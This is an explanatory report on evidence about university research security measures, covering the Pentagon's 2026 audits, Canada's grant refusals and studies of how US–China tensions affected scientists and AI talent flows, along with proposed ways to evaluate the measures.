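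The main reason to review work before release is to catch rare, serious mistakes. Most papers need no restriction, but a lab cannot undo a harmful release, and an hour with a sceptical colleague is a small effort by comparison. Review can also improve a release, for example by getting a warning to the people who can fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

However, the reviewers may not know enough to find the right papers. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories and found that usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern. One of the three authors they interviewed compared peer review to a "coin flip". A computer scientist may not know how forgers work, and a security official may not know which methods are already in textbooks.

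A delay also harms a doctoral student more than a professor with a permanent post. NeurIPS offers some protection, because it did not reject 2026 submissions for resembling work that appeared online after 1 March. The submission deadline was in May, so a student could wait a few weeks without losing much, but after a six-month delay, a rival's paper could count as earlier work.

Restricted access tends to favour insiders. A well-known professor may get the video detector's weights by sending an email, while a student at a little-known university in Nairobi gets no reply. The lab can reduce this unfairness by publishing its criteria, answering every application by a fixed date and having someone outside the project hear appeals.

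Universities can limit the work by reviewing most papers briefly. Suppose a department publishes 400 papers a year. If a colleague spends five minutes on the first question for each paper and sends 20 of them for a ten-hour review, the total is about 233 hours. Full reviews of all 400 would take 4,000 hours, about two full-time jobs, and most of that time would be spent on harmless work.

Each full review should have a deadline, perhaps ten working days. If the reviewers miss it, the lab could post the paper but withhold the weights until they answer. Delaying the paper usually hurts the student more than delaying the weights, and a mistaken release is harder to remedy for weights than for a paper.

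## Evidence on whether the measures reduce leakage

No published study appears to have established whether research security measures, such as checking partners, collecting disclosures, locking down servers and reviewing papers before release, reduce leakage from universities. Most available figures count what officials and universities did rather than how much leaked. The few attempts to find an effect cannot separate it from other changes in the same years.

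### Why counting thefts can mislead

Universities mostly learn about thefts that went wrong, so a measure that makes staff more alert can raise the number of known cases even as it reduces the number of thefts.

Suppose 100 universities together suffer ten serious losses a year and notice two of them. Each university then appoints a research security officer, and the officers halve the losses to five. They also teach people what to look for, so the universities notice 40 percent of losses instead of 20 percent, and the number noticed is still two. If they noticed 60 percent instead, the number would rise to three, and losses would seem to have increased by half after the officers arrived.

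In May 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a two-day workshop on this problem. The Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) reports that participants described theft of fundamental research as often "invisible and unquantifiable" and noted that the number of cases is a poor measure of how much theft anyone prevented. The United States also has no common framework for evaluating research security efforts. Deanna Caputo of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, pointed out that no existing records measure success, so somebody has to collect the data.

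Alexander Angert of the FBI made the most direct claim of success at the workshop, saying that far fewer researchers tied to the Chinese Communist Party now work in the United States, including people with links to its programme for joining civilian and military technology. According to the National Academies' published account, Angert linked this partly to a 2020 presidential proclamation that tightened travel screening, so some of the credit belongs to border controls rather than to universities. Angert gave no figures in that account, and added that China had adapted by hiding the source of its funding, getting research through third parties and hacking. The drop in risky visitors may therefore have reduced leakage or only shifted it to other routes.

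### Activity and results

Because there is no count of losses, most organisations report activity instead. Sarah Stalker-Lehoux of NSF told the workshop that completed training courses might indicate awareness, but that it was unclear whether the training worked. NSF also counts proposals that need mitigation and security questions from its own staff, according to the National Academies. Rice University, which has a team of five for about 300 faculty members, counts how often academics and administrators contact the team.

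Canadian universities publish similar numbers. The University of Alberta's *2024 Safeguarding Research Office Impact Report* lists 405 "engagements" in a year. The University of Calgary's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report* records that staff reviewed 622 grant applications in the first year of Canada's rule on foreign affiliations.

Voluntary questions are probably a better sign than completed courses, because the courses are mandatory. But a rise in questions could mean either that researchers trust the office or that a new rule has confused them. An office whose budget depends on the number of questions also has a reason to count every phone call as one.

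Neither kind of figure measures prevented losses. To estimate those losses from the figures, someone would have to find out what the researcher did differently after the course or the call, and whether that closed a route a thief might have used.

### Whether anyone carries out the rules

Activity figures are more useful for checking whether a rule is applied in practice. The best American evidence on this is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research*, dated 14 May 2025. The report is classified, but the office has released a redacted copy.

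The inspector general found that two people oversaw more than 27,000 academic awards. If each of them worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else, together they would have about nine minutes a year for each award. Military Times reported that the Pentagon had not asked for more staff to do the job.

About 80 percent of the sampled Air Force transactions lacked documents that help reviewers identify foreign income, outside jobs and other conflicts of interest. The Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency also told the inspector general that they had skipped a required yearly check that researchers named in progress reports had not joined a banned talent programme. The Pentagon replied that it knew of the findings and was working to address them.

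A missing form does not mean that research leaked, and most of the missing forms would probably have revealed nothing unusual. The gaps are a bigger problem for evaluating the policy. If leakage stayed the same after the Pentagon introduced its disclosure rules, an evaluator might conclude that disclosure does not work, when the funding offices had often not collected or read the disclosures.

NSF has the same problem as the Pentagon. Stalker-Lehoux said that its security unit could closely review only quantum proposals and some of those on AI and other dual-use subjects, out of about 45,000 proposals a year.

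### The audits of 30 universities

The Pentagon's 2026 audits produced the largest recent count of activity. Notices went to 30 universities on 17 August, with reports due on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). In those two weeks, each university had to review its ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, China's language and culture centres. The Department of War (2026) announced that each university also had to assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research had been exposed and adopt plans to reduce the risk.

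By October the Pentagon had counted more than 80 termination-related actions, or about three for each university. It did not report how many of these concerned listed institutions, how many of the ties involved Pentagon money or unpublished work, or what counts as an action. Ending a joint laboratory and cancelling an exchange agreement unused for years might each count as one.

The assessment of exposed research was the most useful part of the order because it came closest to examining losses. The Pentagon did not publish the results. They may be sensitive, but outsiders would have learned more from an overall figure, such as the number of universities where a listed partner had access to unpublished data, than they did from the number of terminations.

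The universities were also not a random sample. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* (2026) describes the list, which a reporter got from an official and which ranges from Harvard and MIT to Drake University and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma. Nobody explained why these universities were chosen, so the results cannot be extended to other universities or compared with those of a similar group that the Pentagon did not investigate.

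Some of the ties may have become a problem only when the list changed. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told CBS News that most members had moved away from listed partners in the years after the first list appeared (*Pentagon orders "research security audit" at University of Illinois, 29 other schools*, 2026). If she is right, many of the terminations probably involved the large civilian universities that the Pentagon added in July 2026. The council represents the audited institutions and gave no count.

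The universities had strong reasons to end doubtful ties quickly. Their federal funding was at risk, and Military Times reported that the Pentagon publicly praised seven of them for going "above and beyond". Under that pressure, it would make sense for a university to end a harmless partnership rather than spend a month checking it properly. The total is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon can make universities cut ties, but weak evidence that the ties were dangerous.

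### Canada's refusals

Canada publishes more detailed figures. Under its 2021 guidelines, researchers who apply for certain grants with a company partner must assess the security risks and propose ways to reduce them. The funding agency sends doubtful cases to the public safety ministry for a national security review. The Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* accounts for every application.

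| Outcome | July 2021 to March 2023 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funded with the applicant's own plan | 1,029 | 691 |
| Funded with extra security conditions | 1 | 9 |
| Refused on security grounds | 32 | 4 |
| Rejected on scientific merit | 567 | 364 |
| Returned for administrative reasons | 110 | 72 |
| Total | 1,739 | 1,140 |

In the second period, the agencies referred 24 applications, about 2 percent, for review. The reviewers judged seven to be low risk and four too risky to fund. They wanted extra precautions for the other 13, four of which were withdrawn after failing on scientific merit.

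The share refused on security grounds fell from 1.8 percent to 0.4 percent. The University of Regina's *Newsline Research Security* (2025) takes this drop as a sign of better compliance and awareness. That may be right, since applicants who know the rules can drop a risky partner before applying. But the mix of grants also changed. Ten of the 24 referrals came from a biomedical competition that was new to the system, and none of those ended in a security refusal. Refusals fell from 32 to four while conditional approvals rose from one to nine, so reviewers may also have begun to impose conditions where they would once have refused. Some researchers may have taken their risky partnerships to funders that do not ask about them.

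The government figure that comes closest to measuring a change in behaviour is the share of applicants who correctly identified the risks of their projects, which rose from 47 to 65 percent. Some of this improvement may come from a simpler application form with more guidance, which the government introduced in March 2023, just before the second period began.

These figures do not show whether any refusal prevented a loss. The refused projects involved sensitive research and a company with public ties to a state known to target universities, which is a reasonable basis for refusing a grant. But the company might never have taken anything, or it might have funded the work itself after the refusal.

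Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity* does not show whether the ministry's Research Security Centre reduced leakage. The evaluators interviewed 24 people and found that the centre had raised awareness and built good relations with universities, but they did not try to measure losses. An expert panel of the Council of Canadian Academies later assessed Canada's whole approach, and Research Money reported the verdict under the headline *Canada’s approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence*.

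The Canadian government plans to check a random sample of the declarations that researchers make under its newer affiliations rule. This could produce better data, because a random sample gives an estimate of how many declarations are false. Investigations that start from tips find only the cases somebody noticed.

### Wagner's study of Chinese publications

Caroline Wagner, a science policy researcher at Ohio State University, tested whether research security rules had driven researchers away from sensitive partnerships. If they had, the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors should have fallen most in fields with military uses. Wagner used records from Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and sorted the fields into high, medium and low dual-use potential.

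The share of internationally co-authored papers fell in every field that Wagner could analyse, but the total number of China's papers with a foreign co-author rose because China's output grew very fast. China published about 604,000 papers in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. Of these, about 464,000 and 1.08 million were by authors in China alone. Subtracting them leaves roughly 140,000 papers with a foreign co-author in 2018 (23 percent) and 230,000 in 2025 (18 percent).

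The pattern across fields was the opposite of what the deterrence theory predicts. The share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering, materials science, physics and chemical engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields with little military use, such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. Wagner's explanation is that the rules made all collaboration more troublesome, so researchers kept the partnerships they valued most, which were often in the fields that worry governments.

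A simpler explanation, which Wagner also suggests, is that China expanded its domestic research fastest in health and psychology. The study also counts co-authors from all foreign countries together, so the share would stay the same if American rules led Chinese computer scientists to replace American partners with European or Singaporean ones.

Wagner then compared the wording of titles and abstracts in computer science before and after 2018. The samples contained about 4,000 papers with a Chinese address from 2014 to 2017 and 5,000 from 2019 to 2023, along with larger worldwide samples. The table shows the change in how often some terms appeared.

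| Term | Computer science worldwide | Papers with a Chinese address |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | +147% | +629% |
| Jamming | +382% | −51% |
| Surveillance | +17% | −45% |
| Tracking | −19% | −35% |
| Facial recognition | −53% | −100% |
| Face recognition | −32% | −31% |
| Agriculture | +289% | +1,580% |

Wagner interprets the declining use of terms such as "jamming" and "surveillance", and the growing use of civilian terms, as signs that authors describe their work in safer language. The evidence for this is mixed. Use of the full list of dual-use terms rose faster in the Chinese papers (122 percent) than worldwide (86 percent). "Drone" appeared seven times as often, which is unlikely if authors were trying to avoid attention. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample, but "face recognition", which means the same thing, declined no faster than elsewhere. The frequency of rare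 terms can also vary widely by chance in a sample of this size, and Wagner calls the results preliminary.

The paper is a conference draft with some inconsistencies. It gives the number of fields as 27, 24 and 20 in different places, and puts the growth in China's output at 54 percent although the figures more than double.

Wagner says the study cannot establish cause. It has no comparison group of similar researchers unaffected by the rules, and the pandemic and China's growth happened in the same years. Because the study counts papers, it also misses partnerships that professors were too nervous to start and work that moved into secret programmes.

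Even a perfect version of the study would measure collaboration rather than leakage. Disclosure rules are supposed to let honest partnerships continue, so they could reduce leakage without changing the number of joint papers. The study is better evidence against the claim that the rules have already pushed Chinese computer science out of international research.

### No comparison of universities with and without officers

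No study appears to have compared losses at institutions that have a research security officer with losses at similar institutions that do not, which would be the most relevant evidence for a university. The field is still setting its research priorities. The National Science Foundation's *Workshop to Identify Research on Research Security (RORS) Needs in Higher Education* describes a $99,745 grant for a meeting at which officers from growing research universities would help set them.

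A simple comparison of leakage at universities with and without research security officers could easily mislead. Universities with officers tend to have more federal money and more sensitive work, so they may lose more regardless of what the officer does. They are also more likely to notice leaks when they happen.

According to Rice University's *Rice to lead first national research security survey*, NSF is paying for a national survey of how often researchers have met with coercion, deception, theft of intellectual property or improper rewards. Tam Dao, who runs research security at Rice and previously led many research security investigations for the FBI, is working on it with Kenny Evans, Randolph Stevenson and Claudia Neuhauser. The survey should at least improve the baseline figures, but no results appear to be public yet.

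Researchers may not want to admit that they lost data or accepted a secret payment, so the team will use a version of the crosswise method. Each respondent sees a sensitive statement, such as "someone has taken my unpublished work", and a harmless one that is true of a known share of people, such as "my mother was born in January, February or March" (about a quarter). The respondent reports only whether the two statements have the same answer, so nobody can tell which person has lost work.

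If nobody had lost work, 75 percent of respondents would report matching answers. If 5 percent had, 72.5 percent would, so the team can use the share of matching answers to estimate how many respondents lost work. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be more than 5 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 5 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 10 percent. With 10,000 respondents, the margin would be just under 2 points.

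Careless answers can also distort the estimate. If a tenth of respondents answered at random, it would rise from 5 to 9.5 percent. In 2021, Stevenson and Yuki Atsusaka developed a version of the method that corrects for this by adding a question whose true answer researchers already know.

The survey can measure how often researchers in each discipline notice these approaches, but it cannot count thefts that the victims never discovered. A single round also cannot show whether officers help. The team could start to examine that by repeating the survey and recording which universities had appointed an officer in the meantime.

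### A test using the $50 million threshold

The federal rules may create a natural experiment, because only universities above the $50 million threshold will have to certify a research security programme. A university with $52 million in federal research money is probably much like one with $48 million in other respects. If universities just above the threshold later have less leakage than those just below it, the programmes are a plausible reason.

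The agencies' different deadlines allow a second comparison. If NASA requires certification a year before the National Institutes of Health (NIH) does, researchers could compare leakage during that year at universities that depend mostly on NASA with leakage at those that depend mostly on NIH.

Both designs have practical problems. The rules require a programme but not an officer, so the researchers would first have to check that officers are more common above the threshold. Some universities below it will set up a programme anyway, and many will start before their deadline. An officer appointed to satisfy NASA will also protect projects that other agencies fund.

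The larger problem is that known losses are rare. Suppose one in 50 universities detects a serious loss each year, and having an officer halves that rate. With 100 universities in each group, the researchers should expect about two cases a year among those without officers and one among those with them. In about four years out of ten, the universities with officers would, by chance, have at least as many cases as the others.

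The study would need roughly 2,300 universities on each side of the threshold for one year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual statistical standard. The United States has far fewer universities than that near the threshold. Following 100 on each side would take 23 years, and the deadlines would have passed long before then. If the officers also doubled the share of losses that universities noticed, the expected count would be two on each side, and no sample would be large enough to detect the effect.

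Researchers could instead measure common weaknesses that outsiders can check the same way at every university. With the universities' permission, a testing team could count departed visitors' accounts that are still active on the AI cluster, look for sponsors' data in open folders, and send staff a fake login page. If 40 percent of universities failed such a test and having an officer cut that to 20 percent, a study would need about 80 universities with officers and 80 without to detect the difference. The study would not measure theft directly, but its results would not depend on universities noticing thefts.

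Other proposals from the workshop are harder to apply to AI. According to the National Academies, Jason Owen-Smith of the University of Michigan suggested looking for "excess simultaneity", meaning more near-identical discoveries in different places than is normal for a field. In AI, unconnected groups often post similar ideas within weeks of each other because they read the same papers, so a leak would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. Owen-Smith also proposed checking old risk assessments against what became of the projects. That could show whether the projects reviewers considered risky caused more trouble, although only for those that received funding.

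Workshop participants also suggested introducing new measures in phases, with a review before each extension. A funding agency could do this by paying for officers at 160 volunteer universities, half of them chosen at random to start two years before the rest. At $150,000 a year each, the first 80 officers would cost $24 million over those two years, excluding the cost of the testing team.

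## Evidence on what the measures cost open research

The downsides of research security are easier to study than its benefits, because papers, grants and changes of employer leave records and most thefts do not. Several large studies have found that scientists in the United States with ties to China did worse after 2018 than comparable colleagues. But these studies measure the effect of the whole political climate, including the prosecutions and anti-Asian hostility, and none isolates the effect of a disclosure form or a partner check.

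### Fear among scientists of Chinese origin

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, around the time the China Initiative ended. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65 percent worried about working with China, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid applying, apparently because more of them were afraid to do research at all.

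The true percentages are probably lower. Nobody has a full list of such scientists to sample from, so the survey relied on volunteers, and frightened people had more reason to answer. The survey was also done for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to the arrest of the MIT professor Gang Chen. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Two similar surveys gave similar results, but they may have the same weakness.

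Research policy was only one source of the fear. When asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent of respondents cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers, and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence, which simpler university forms would not address.

Far more scientists consider leaving than actually leave. Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists had moved back to China. By 2018, the yearly number of returning junior scholars was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021 it was five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. Returns sped up after 2018, but most of the growth came before the China Initiative could have had any effect.

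### Output and grants

Researchers usually measure the damage to scientists' work by comparing US scientists who had co-authors in China with US scientists whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. A fall in output across both groups may have a general cause, such as the pandemic, but if output falls mainly among those with co-authors in China, tension with China is a more plausible cause.

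*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, makes this comparison for more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021, a period that includes the NIH inquiries into foreign ties. Scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the others, especially when citations were taken into account. Their citation impact fell by 10 percent, according to ABC 17 News. The decline was greater in fields that had received more NIH money and had worked more with China, as one would expect if the inquiries were the cause. Much of the data comes from PubMed, a biomedical database, so the 10 percent figure may not apply to computer science.

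A newer study, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers science and engineering as a whole. The study compared 6,926 US scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 matched scientists who had worked only with other countries. Before 2019 the two groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the change in the other group's funding would predict. For example, if the other group's average fell from $100,000 to $97,000, theirs would have fallen from $100,000 to about $80,000.

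By the end of 2021, 8 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. The losses were concentrated in areas such as engineering and computing. Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 percent of those with Chinese co-authors but 64 percent of those in that group who stopped, which works out to roughly 9 percent of the Asian scientists and 6.5 percent of the rest.

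Li and colleagues counted the grants scientists received, so the funding figure could mean that agencies rejected these scientists more often or that the scientists applied less. The survey suggests that at least some applied less.

Other ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States seem to have suffered too. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that these researchers' productivity fell by 8 to 11 percent. Their rate of leaving rose by 10 percent, or about 11 departures for every 10 before. The paper also found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating.

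### Changing the subject

A scientist can also respond by moving to a safer topic. Gang Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues measured such moves by checking whether scientists' new papers cited different journals than their earlier papers did. From 2019, scientists with Chinese co-authors changed topic more than the comparison scientists did.

The scientists who changed topic did not lose a significant amount of federal funding relative to the comparison scientists, but those who kept their old topics did. Changing topic did not protect junior scientists or those of Asian descent, however, and in high-risk fields, such as sensors and digital hardware, it was associated with even larger losses. Li and colleagues defined a high-risk field as one where many scientists had stopped publishing, so the poor funding results in these fields are not surprising. Papers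 on a new topic also tended to receive fewer citations.

These moves are probably the best available measure of abandoned work, although a change of topic is not always a loss. If a professor switches from designing sensors to studying ocean currents, for example, the country gains an oceanographer in place of a sensor researcher.

The study is itself an example of the kind of collaboration it describes. Two of its four authors work at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is on the Section 1286 list, so their co-author at Northwestern University could face conditions on a new Pentagon grant for having worked with them.

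### The effect on research in China

Chinese scientists' research also suffered. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) used the Scopus database to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative. The average quality of their papers and of their co-authors fell. According to the paper's 2023 version, they also turned away from American partners and towards more basic research.

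Flynn and colleagues did not see the same drop in productivity among researchers in China as among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States. This is compatible with what Aghion and colleagues found, because they looked only at people with earlier American ties, and because the quality of papers can fall without their number falling. Together, the two studies suggest that the tensions hurt some Chinese researchers without slowing Chinese science much overall.

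### Joint AI papers

AI research in the United States and China began to separate long before the recent security rules. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Countries that publish more tend to have more joint papers with everyone, so a simple count of joint papers can mislead. Gallo and colleagues therefore estimated how many papers each pair of countries would share if researchers chose foreign partners at random, given how much each country collaborates overall.

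The number of US-Chinese AI papers has grown, but since the 2000s it has lagged further behind that estimate. Two other estimation methods gave the same pattern. The rules may have widened the gap, but attributing all of it to them would overstate their effect.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between China and the United States. It also cites an estimate that joint US-Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. The security measures could explain this timing, but so could the pandemic.

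### Where AI researchers go

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 authors from the 2019 NeurIPS conference who had taken their first degree in China and then worked at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. The margin of error for a sample of 100 is about 7 percentage points either way, but clearly most of them stayed.

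Yet a growing share of China's AI graduates work in China. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, 37 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were at Chinese institutions in 2019. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* puts the share at 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025, using a sample of more than 10,000 authors for 2025.

Both can be true because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States, while the rising share includes everyone who has entered the field since. Suppose there were 100 China-educated authors in 2019, with 56 in the United States, 37 in China and seven elsewhere. If 87 percent of the 56 stay and six move to China, China has 43 of the original 100. Now add 300 younger authors, 78 percent of whom work in China. China then has 277 of the 400, or 69 percent, even though 87 percent of the original US group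 stayed.

The main change is therefore in who arrives, which a university would miss if it looked only at resignations. The few who leave can still matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

The United States still attracts far more talent than it loses. In 2025 it had 30 China-educated researchers for every US-educated one in China, down from 46 in 2022, according to the Carnegie Endowment. China is trying to change this with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers (The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026)).

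The Carnegie Endowment says better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules are likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay at home. It cites a 2020 proclamation that suspended entry for some Chinese students and researchers. This appears to be the measure that an FBI official credited with reducing the number of risky visitors, so the same measure can be counted as a benefit or a cost, depending on the account.

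### Separating research security from other causes

| Other cause | How well the studies separate it from research security |
|---|---|
| The pandemic | Fairly well in Jia and colleagues and Li and colleagues, because the comparison scientists lived through it too. But China's borders stayed closed until 2023, which hurt work with China more. |
| Visa limits | Fairly well for scientists already settled in the United States, but not for new students or for the share of AI graduates who stay in China. |
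| US funding cuts since 2025 | Completely in Jia and colleagues, whose data end in 2021, but not in the 2025 talent figures. |
| China's own growth | Best in Gallo and colleagues, who allow for how much each country collaborates. It probably explains part of the talent figures. |
| Prosecutions and public hostility | Not at all. |

The last row matters most for a university. The NIH inquiries, the China Initiative and the first new disclosure demands all began within months of one another, so a drop after 2018 could be due to any of them. Flynn and colleagues concluded that formal policy changes alone could not explain their results, which they attributed to a chilling effect from perceived hostility. If they are right, most of the measured damage came from that perception rather than from the rules themselves.

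Most of the data are also too old to show the effect of today's rules. Researchers in these studies had not taken the compulsory training, and the Pentagon had not yet published its current decision matrix. A new survey would be hard to interpret because researchers now have other reasons to leave. In March 2025 about 75 percent of more than 1,600 US-based researchers told the journal Nature that they were considering leaving because of conditions under the Trump administration, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. That poll covered researchers in general, so a Chinese-born professor who wants to leave today may have the same reasons as everyone else.

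### Paperwork and lost projects

These studies count papers, grants and people rather than hours spent on forms, but training time can be roughly estimated. If 2,000 researchers at a university each take the one-hour course once a year, they spend 2,000 hours on it, about as many as one full-time employee works in a year. Partner checks and travel reviews take longer but affect fewer people.

The fear of making a mistake may harm open research more than the paperwork does. Xie and colleagues asked the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants why they felt that way. About 84 percent feared legal liability for errors in forms and disclosures, and 66 percent worried that their Chinese collaborations would bring them under suspicion. Counting the hours spent on forms would miss this harm, because professors who never apply don't fill them in.

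Interviews provide some evidence on projects that never began. Scientists described a reluctance to start or continue work with Chinese partners, and Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* adds that they can lose talented researchers and access to laboratories and equipment as a result. The damage may last, as R&D World quotes Britta Glennon, one of the researchers behind the study of Chinese students, as saying that losing a collaborator "permanently hurts their productivity".

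Other losses are hard to quantify. After the Pentagon's August 2026 order, the University of North Carolina ended a study-abroad programme with Fudan University, according to AMAC's *Pentagon Orders Universities to Cut Ties With Chinese Military*. Undergraduates in Shanghai have no obvious access to Pentagon research, so the security gain was probably small. Times Higher Education reported that Australia's foreign minister closed the Australian National University's joint science college with Shandong University. The college had room for 1,200 students, and it was unclear whether those already enrolled could finish their degrees.

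### Reactions to the 2026 audits

University leaders objected more to how the Pentagon ordered the audits than to the idea of checking partners. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education complained that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). Her council had helped draw up the first version of the list. She also feared the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships formed before the list existed.

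Physics World contacted some of the universities for its article *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* but got no response. The article noted that losing Pentagon money could close entire research groups or departments, so the universities' silence is not good evidence that they agreed with the order.

Scholars were more willing to comment. Philip Altbach of Boston College told Times Higher Education that the best policy was to keep research ties with China and verify them, because Chinese research is improving. Hamish Coates, who holds posts in Australia and China, saw the change as part of a wider return to national priorities in higher education.

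The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Zhu Ying, a professor in Chongqing, as saying that the measures showed an anti-China bias. It also quoted Weng Dongdong, who works on virtual reality at the Beijing Institute of Technology, a listed university, as saying that American partners had ended ties with the university several times. The newspaper has an obvious interest in presenting the policy as a failure, but it is plausible that a listed university lost partners.

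### Losses that the policy intended

A study that uses the drop in joint papers to measure harm to open research will include collaborations that the policy was meant to end, such as a university's work with a Chinese missile laboratory.

ASPI, the think tank that runs the China Defence Universities Tracker, sees the fall in joint work as a sign of success. Its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that US-Chinese collaboration in critical technologies peaked in 2019 and concludes that policies to protect research are having an effect. CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that less Chinese access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider impact, but it wants policymakers to understand what the United States could lose.

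Supporters also point to the kind of partner involved. AMAC, a conservative advocacy group, cites an August 2026 report from an Air Force institute on how 98 Chinese military laboratories dealt with institutions abroad, including American universities. Their contacts ranged from conference lectures to joint product development. Ending joint product development is easy to defend, but a conference lecture usually gives the audience little that it could not read in a paper.

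These studies did not sort the lost work by risk, so they cannot settle how much of it deserved to end. The available evidence suggests that the deterrent was poorly targeted. Li and colleagues included scientists from every technical field who had written a few papers with Chinese colleagues a decade earlier, so most of those who lost funding probably never worked with a military laboratory. Wagner's findings also suggest that governments made collaboration harder without suppressing it in sensitive areas.

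### Whether clear rules or an officer would help

If vague suspicion causes most of the harm, clear rules could reduce it. Professors have less reason to avoid federal grants if they know exactly which positions to report and are promised that an honest correction will not lead to prosecution. That promise might reassure the 84 percent who feared liability for mistakes.

But a clear rule reassures people only if it does not change after they have followed it. The Section 1286 list is public and specific, yet the Pentagon can impose conditions because of papers that researchers wrote before it listed their partner institution. The Pentagon could fix this by counting only papers begun after the listing. It would then overlook some old ties that matter, but researchers could not have known from the list to avoid them.

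None of these studies tested whether a research security officer's advice makes researchers less afraid. The nearest evidence, from Xie and colleagues, is discouraging. After accounting for fear, they found that respondents' views of their university's leadership did not significantly predict whether they wanted to avoid grants or leave the country. That finding may not apply to an officer who works directly with professors, for example by checking a form with them. An officer could also make researchers more afraid if they see the office as another one that might report them.

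The effect of officers on researchers' fear would be much easier to test than their effect on leakage, because fear is common and known thefts are rare. Suppose a funding agency pays for officers at some universities, chosen at random, and later asks Chinese-origin researchers there and elsewhere whether they are avoiding federal grants. If officers cut the share from 45 to 35 percent, a survey of about 375 researchers in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The survey would need somewhat more people than that, because colleagues at the same university tend to give similar answers.
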